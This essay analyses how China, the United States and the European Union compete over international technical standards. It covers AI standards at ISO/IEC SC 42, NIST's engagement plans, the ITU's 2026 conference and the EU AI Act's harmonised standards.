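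Fan named neither the bodies nor a document, and "adopted" could mean several things. European standards bodies might have republished the text as a European standard, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001, or referred to it in a standard of their own. Companies that follow the text would gain a presumption of compliance with EU law only if the European Commission also cited it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Fan did not claim this, and called the text only a "technical reference". Without a catalogue entry or a citation to support it, the statement is weak evidence of Chinese influence on European law.

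The type of standard also limits how far it could favour China. According to Fan, it sets out a process for managing data quality throughout the data's life. Such a standard specifies the steps an organisation should take, and there is little reason for it to require a particular company's product. The details could still be biased, for example if the required steps matched procedures that Chinese companies already used. Finding such a bias would require comparing the clauses with common practice in China and elsewhere. The project leader's nationality cannot establish it, particularly as the text also needed other countries' votes.

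If confirmed, European adoption of the text could be read as evidence that China had gained influence, but also that European experts, who were free to write something else, had found the text useful.

### Replies to the alarm

Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021) saw no current cause for concern that China might exert unfair influence. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published their report, *Standardizing the Future*, in partnership with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes the American technology industry. Neaher and colleagues compared nine countries' shares of the votes in 39 standards bodies. The United States held at least half the votes in eleven of them, and China in none. China led in a few bodies, including 3GPP, where it had 19 percent of the voting members and the United States had 13 percent.

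These figures are better evidence against the claim that China dominates standards bodies than against the claim that it influences them. Each country has one vote in ISO, so China's share of about one percent does not indicate who drafted a standard. In many of the other bodies the members are companies, which Neaher and colleagues assigned to countries by the location of their headquarters. The data are from July 2021. Their interviewees from law enforcement also raised the possibility that seemingly independent companies might be acting for the Chinese government, which a count of votes would not detect.

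Their other argument is that political support cannot save an inferior standard. In 1967 France adopted its own colour television system, SECAM, and encouraged its former colonies to do the same. Most of Europe chose a West German system that was easier to edit, and even countries that had started with SECAM began to switch. But SECAM did not begin to disappear until the late 2000s, when digital television replaced it, so a government-backed standard survived in some markets for about 40 years. China could likewise fail to set a global standard and still keep other countries tied to its suppliers for a long time.

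A country that accepts a railway built to Chinese standards may depend on Chinese companies to maintain it. Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for this kind of dependence along the Belt and Road and found few cases beyond railways. They could not tell whether the problem was rare or poorly documented.

They consider it debatable how worried others should be when a government that uses standards as industrial policy lawfully gains power over those standards. But they think the practical response is much the same either way. In 2023 they thought the US government would run a greater risk by trying to disrupt the system, particularly by withdrawing public funding or banning Chinese participants, than by trusting standards bodies to continue their work. American and European standards experts told them that excluding China altogether would probably destroy the international system.

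Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals already meet more scepticism in international bodies. Some of it is reasonable after so many poor submissions, but even without a ban, a committee that judges a proposal by its country of origin may also reject good work.

Sheehan and Feldgoise would rather have the United States survey standards participants directly, work with its allies to track attempts at manipulation, and help more Americans take part. They cite an estimate that one engineer's participation costs more than $300,000 a year, which few small companies or civil society groups can afford. They propose paying some of those groups' travel and salary costs, extending research tax breaks to standards work, and speeding up visas so that more meetings can take place in the United States. They would focus the monitoring on fast-moving fields such as 5G and on vulnerable bodies such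 as ITU-T. If a survey found that manipulation often succeeded, they would support a much stronger response.

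## How have the United States and the European Union responded?

The United States and the European Union both want more of their own experts in standards bodies, but they have different tools. The US government cannot direct American standards work, because the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is private and companies supply most of the experts, but it can pay for research, change export rules and lobby other governments. The EU can also give a standard legal weight, since a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with European law.

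### The 2023 US strategy

The Biden administration set out its policy in May 2023 in the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, which covers eight fields, including AI. The strategy accuses "strategic competitors" of tilting standards to serve "military-industrial policies and autocratic objectives", but China is the only competitor it names. It says China uses investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals, and steers work towards the bodies where it has the most influence. It adds that in some sectors China often acts through "proxy companies" to promote standards that serve only to entrench its dominance.

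The administration gave no examples or sources for these accusations. Complaints about political decisions in ITU-T support some of them. The claim about proxy companies that ignore technical merit is harder to reconcile with Huawei's record in 3GPP.

The remedies were milder than the accusations. The administration did not propose to exclude Chinese participants or to put officials in charge of American companies' standards work. It set four objectives:

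| Objective | Problem | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | New standards depend on research | More federal research funding; grants that cover standards work |
| Participation | Companies stay away if a technology is immature, if they fear for their intellectual property or if they have more urgent priorities | Fewer legal obstacles, shorter waits for visas, more contact between officials and companies, more leadership posts |
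| Workforce | US leadership posts in ISO fell by 10 percent between 2016 and 2021 | University courses, training for small companies, a Standards Center of Excellence run from outside government |
| Integrity and inclusivity | China and others try to bend the process | Information-sharing with allies, help for developing countries to take part |

The strategy mentions the $210 billion requested for all federal research and development in the 2024 budget, but it gives no figure for sending engineers to standards meetings.

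Its explanation of why companies stay away is also a good argument for stronger government action. In quantum technology, for example, standards work began while the American industry was still young. A system that relies on companies has few people to send at that stage unless a government or university pays. The same is true of traffic signals and other infrastructure, where the public gains a lot from a common standard but no single company gains enough to do the work. Companies also cannot replace the government in the ITU, where states make the final decisions.

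### What Huawei's listing cost

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to supply Huawei with American technology. IEEE, an American organisation, responded by barring Huawei's employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals, though they could still attend IEEE standards meetings, submit proposals and vote. Chinese academics protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals. IEEE lifted the restrictions within about a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

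The listing caused a longer-lasting problem for American companies, because an engineer who discussed unpublished technology in a meeting with Huawei might be making an export that needed a licence. Some American companies therefore held back in committees where Huawei could speak freely. In June 2020, the Commerce Department allowed them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in September 2022 it extended this permission to sharing with other listed companies. The 2023 strategy cites the 2022 change as an example of removing barriers to American participation.

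Kerry's title, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, adapts "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. For standards, this means keeping restrictions narrow and committees open. The Huawei case and Carnegie's warning that excluding China could destroy the international system both support this approach. A government might still have moral reasons to exclude a company that supplies surveillance equipment for use in Xinjiang, but it should not expect this to increase its influence.

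### From strategy to delivery

The White House followed the strategy with an implementation roadmap in July 2024, the *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. Agencies had to pay for the immediate actions from existing budgets, and the longer-term ones depended on future funding requests to Congress. Many of the immediate actions were modest, such as steps to "track" current programmes or "identify opportunities" for more work. Others were more practical. ANSI worked with the State Department to update its visa guidance for delegates, and agencies were to maintain a shared database of their standards work.

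The roadmap cites Kerry on the need for a wide range of participants in AI standards. It also says that cooperation with like-minded governments is "not intended to encourage bloc voting". That assurance matters because Washington accuses China of bloc voting. It may be hard to keep in practice, since allies that compare views on a proposal before a ballot are already close to agreeing how to vote.

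In the same month NIST published a plan specifically for AI. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorts possible subjects for standards into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready, at least in part | Terminology, testing methods, security, the origins of digital content, incident response |
| Needs more scientific work | Energy use, datasets for testing, checks that an organisation meets a standard |
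| Needs basic research | Explaining how a system reaches its decisions, dividing work between people and AI |

NIST argues that a standard written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even "technically incoherent". This gives American delegates a technical reason to resist a premature proposal from any country, including their own. NIST recommends running joint projects with other governments, translating important documents, and training people in developing countries, and none of the plan's priorities or recommended actions mentions China.

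NIST wrote the plan under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and promised the president a progress report within 180 days. The report would have been due the same week in January 2025 that President Trump revoked the order. A new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025).

NIST kept the plan and reissued it in April 2025. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as "minor editorial updates". Its summary omits Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute's consortium, both of which appeared in the equivalent passage of the 2024 edition. In March 2026, NIST staff were still presenting the same three tiers.

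The strategy's work with developing countries fared worse. The roadmap had described programmes run by USAID, the US foreign aid agency, as a "key element" of efforts to align other countries' views with American aims. The Trump administration closed the agency in July 2025, although the State Department took over some of its programmes. Meanwhile, China was expanding its own standards work in developing countries.

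### Policy under Trump

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The section lists the United Nations, the ITU, the OECD and several others, but not ISO, IEC or IEEE. Most of its criticism is of "burdensome regulations" and codes of conduct that conflict with American values. Its one specific criticism of China is that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The ITU had dropped a proposed facial recognition standard four years earlier.

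The section recommends only that the State and Commerce departments "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It sets no budget or deadline. Elsewhere, the plan more practically proposes exporting complete packages of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards. If other countries bought them, American specifications could become de facto standards without a committee vote.

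Critics mostly accept the plan's aim but question its method. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the effort to counter China in these bodies, but finds that the plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles. Another Atlantic Council analysis argues that the plan undermines consensus-based work on AI governance in the same bodies. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls the administration's attitude to international bodies inconsistent and arguably hostile. These criticisms seem fair, because the United States has only one vote in an ISO ballot and needs the support of the countries that the plan treats as obstacles.

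NIST's own work has changed less than the politics around it. In March 2025, NIST announced its "zero drafts" project, which closely resembles the "seed documents" in Biden's roadmap. The first two subjects were testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. A year later, staff were still turning the outlines into draft text and had not begun drafts on the other two subjects they had offered, synthetic content and terminology. ISO gives a project three years, so this pace isn't slow by comparison, but NIST's project was meant to speed up the development of standards.

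NIST also contributes to existing projects. In March 2026 it listed 14 projects or series in SC 42 and its joint groups, including one on AI incident reports for which it supplies an editor. The list also includes ISO/IEC TS 25568, the Chinese-led guidance on the risks of generative AI. Contributing to that guidance is a sensible way to pursue one of NIST's stated goals, combating "adversaries' growing influence", because American experts can improve the text or object to it only if they are in the working group.

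The most promising American project may be the one on AI agents, which NIST launched in February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs it with other agencies. They plan to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Agent protocols could lock users in, and no design has clearly won yet.

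The initiative began with requests for comment and listening sessions, so it is too early to judge its results. NIST described it as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". That wording may appeal to Congress, but it conflicts with NIST's 2024 advice that people are more likely to adopt a standard if they see it as neutral between nations.

### The ITU as a diplomatic contest

In 2022, the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin defeated a Russian candidate for ITU secretary-general by 139 votes to 25. She replaced Zhao Houlin of China, who had served two terms. In 2023, the Biden administration cited her election as a sign that the decline in American leadership posts was beginning to reverse.

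Member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, as Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. A majority that large must include many countries that often disagree with Washington, so it is better evidence of her own standing than of support for American policy. The secretary-general also has limited power over standards. She runs the organisation and can influence its priorities, but study groups write the standards and another elected official heads the standards bureau.

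The election took place at the ITU's three-week conference in Doha, where member states set its priorities for the next four years. The United States proposed changes to Resolution 214, which covers the ITU's work on AI. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the proposal would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and delete mentions of concerns that members share. It would also bar the ITU from work that supports the governance, regulation or ethics of AI.

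The ITU's weak safeguards against political decisions are an argument for narrowing its role. But many developing countries rely on its standards and cannot afford to send experts to several other bodies. If Washington tries to stop work they find useful, it may lose their support on other questions. China can then point to its 2025 governance plan and present itself as the more cooperative power.

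The conference ended on 27 November. Delegates agreed in broad terms to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international AI standards, and help developing countries build skills, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. They also agreed to advance AI in "smart sustainable cities", a field in which Chinese editors have been prominent. Washington and Beijing could probably both accept these priorities without much difficulty.

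According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the Final Acts. Only authorised users can read the provisional text. The ITU's published summary of its priorities keeps the term "AI" and does not mention governance or ethics, but it is not enough to show which parts of the American proposal the delegates accepted.

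### Europe's different position

The European Commission published its standardisation strategy in February 2022, more than a year before the United States published its own. The Commission wanted more European influence in international bodies and worried about foreign influence over standards written in Europe. Companies have votes in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and its members include American and Chinese companies. Under a law the EU adopted later in 2022, only the national standards bodies of EU and associated countries can take the main decisions on a standard that the Commission requests. Foreign companies can still send experts and help with the drafting.

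The EU's AI Act makes standards more important because it sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed making the date depend on when standards and other support were ready. The latest dates would be December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

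If the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". A company that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance, while one that does not must show that its own solution is at least as good. This power puts pressure on the standards bodies to finish. It also means that officials could write technical rules themselves, which American governments of both parties have tried to avoid.

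European bodies can adopt ISO and IEC texts unchanged, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard lets an organisation set its own objectives, while the AI Act requires it to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European experts have therefore drafted a separate quality management standard for the Act, prEN 18286. This difference in requirements limits what the United States or China can gain in Europe through SC 42.

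Companies that sell in several markets may have to meet a separate European standard in addition to the international one, which would raise their costs. The US and the EU tried to reduce differences in standards through their Trade and Technology Council, where they agreed to share information on standards and produced a joint list of AI terms. EU and Chinese officials also discussed AI at a digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023.
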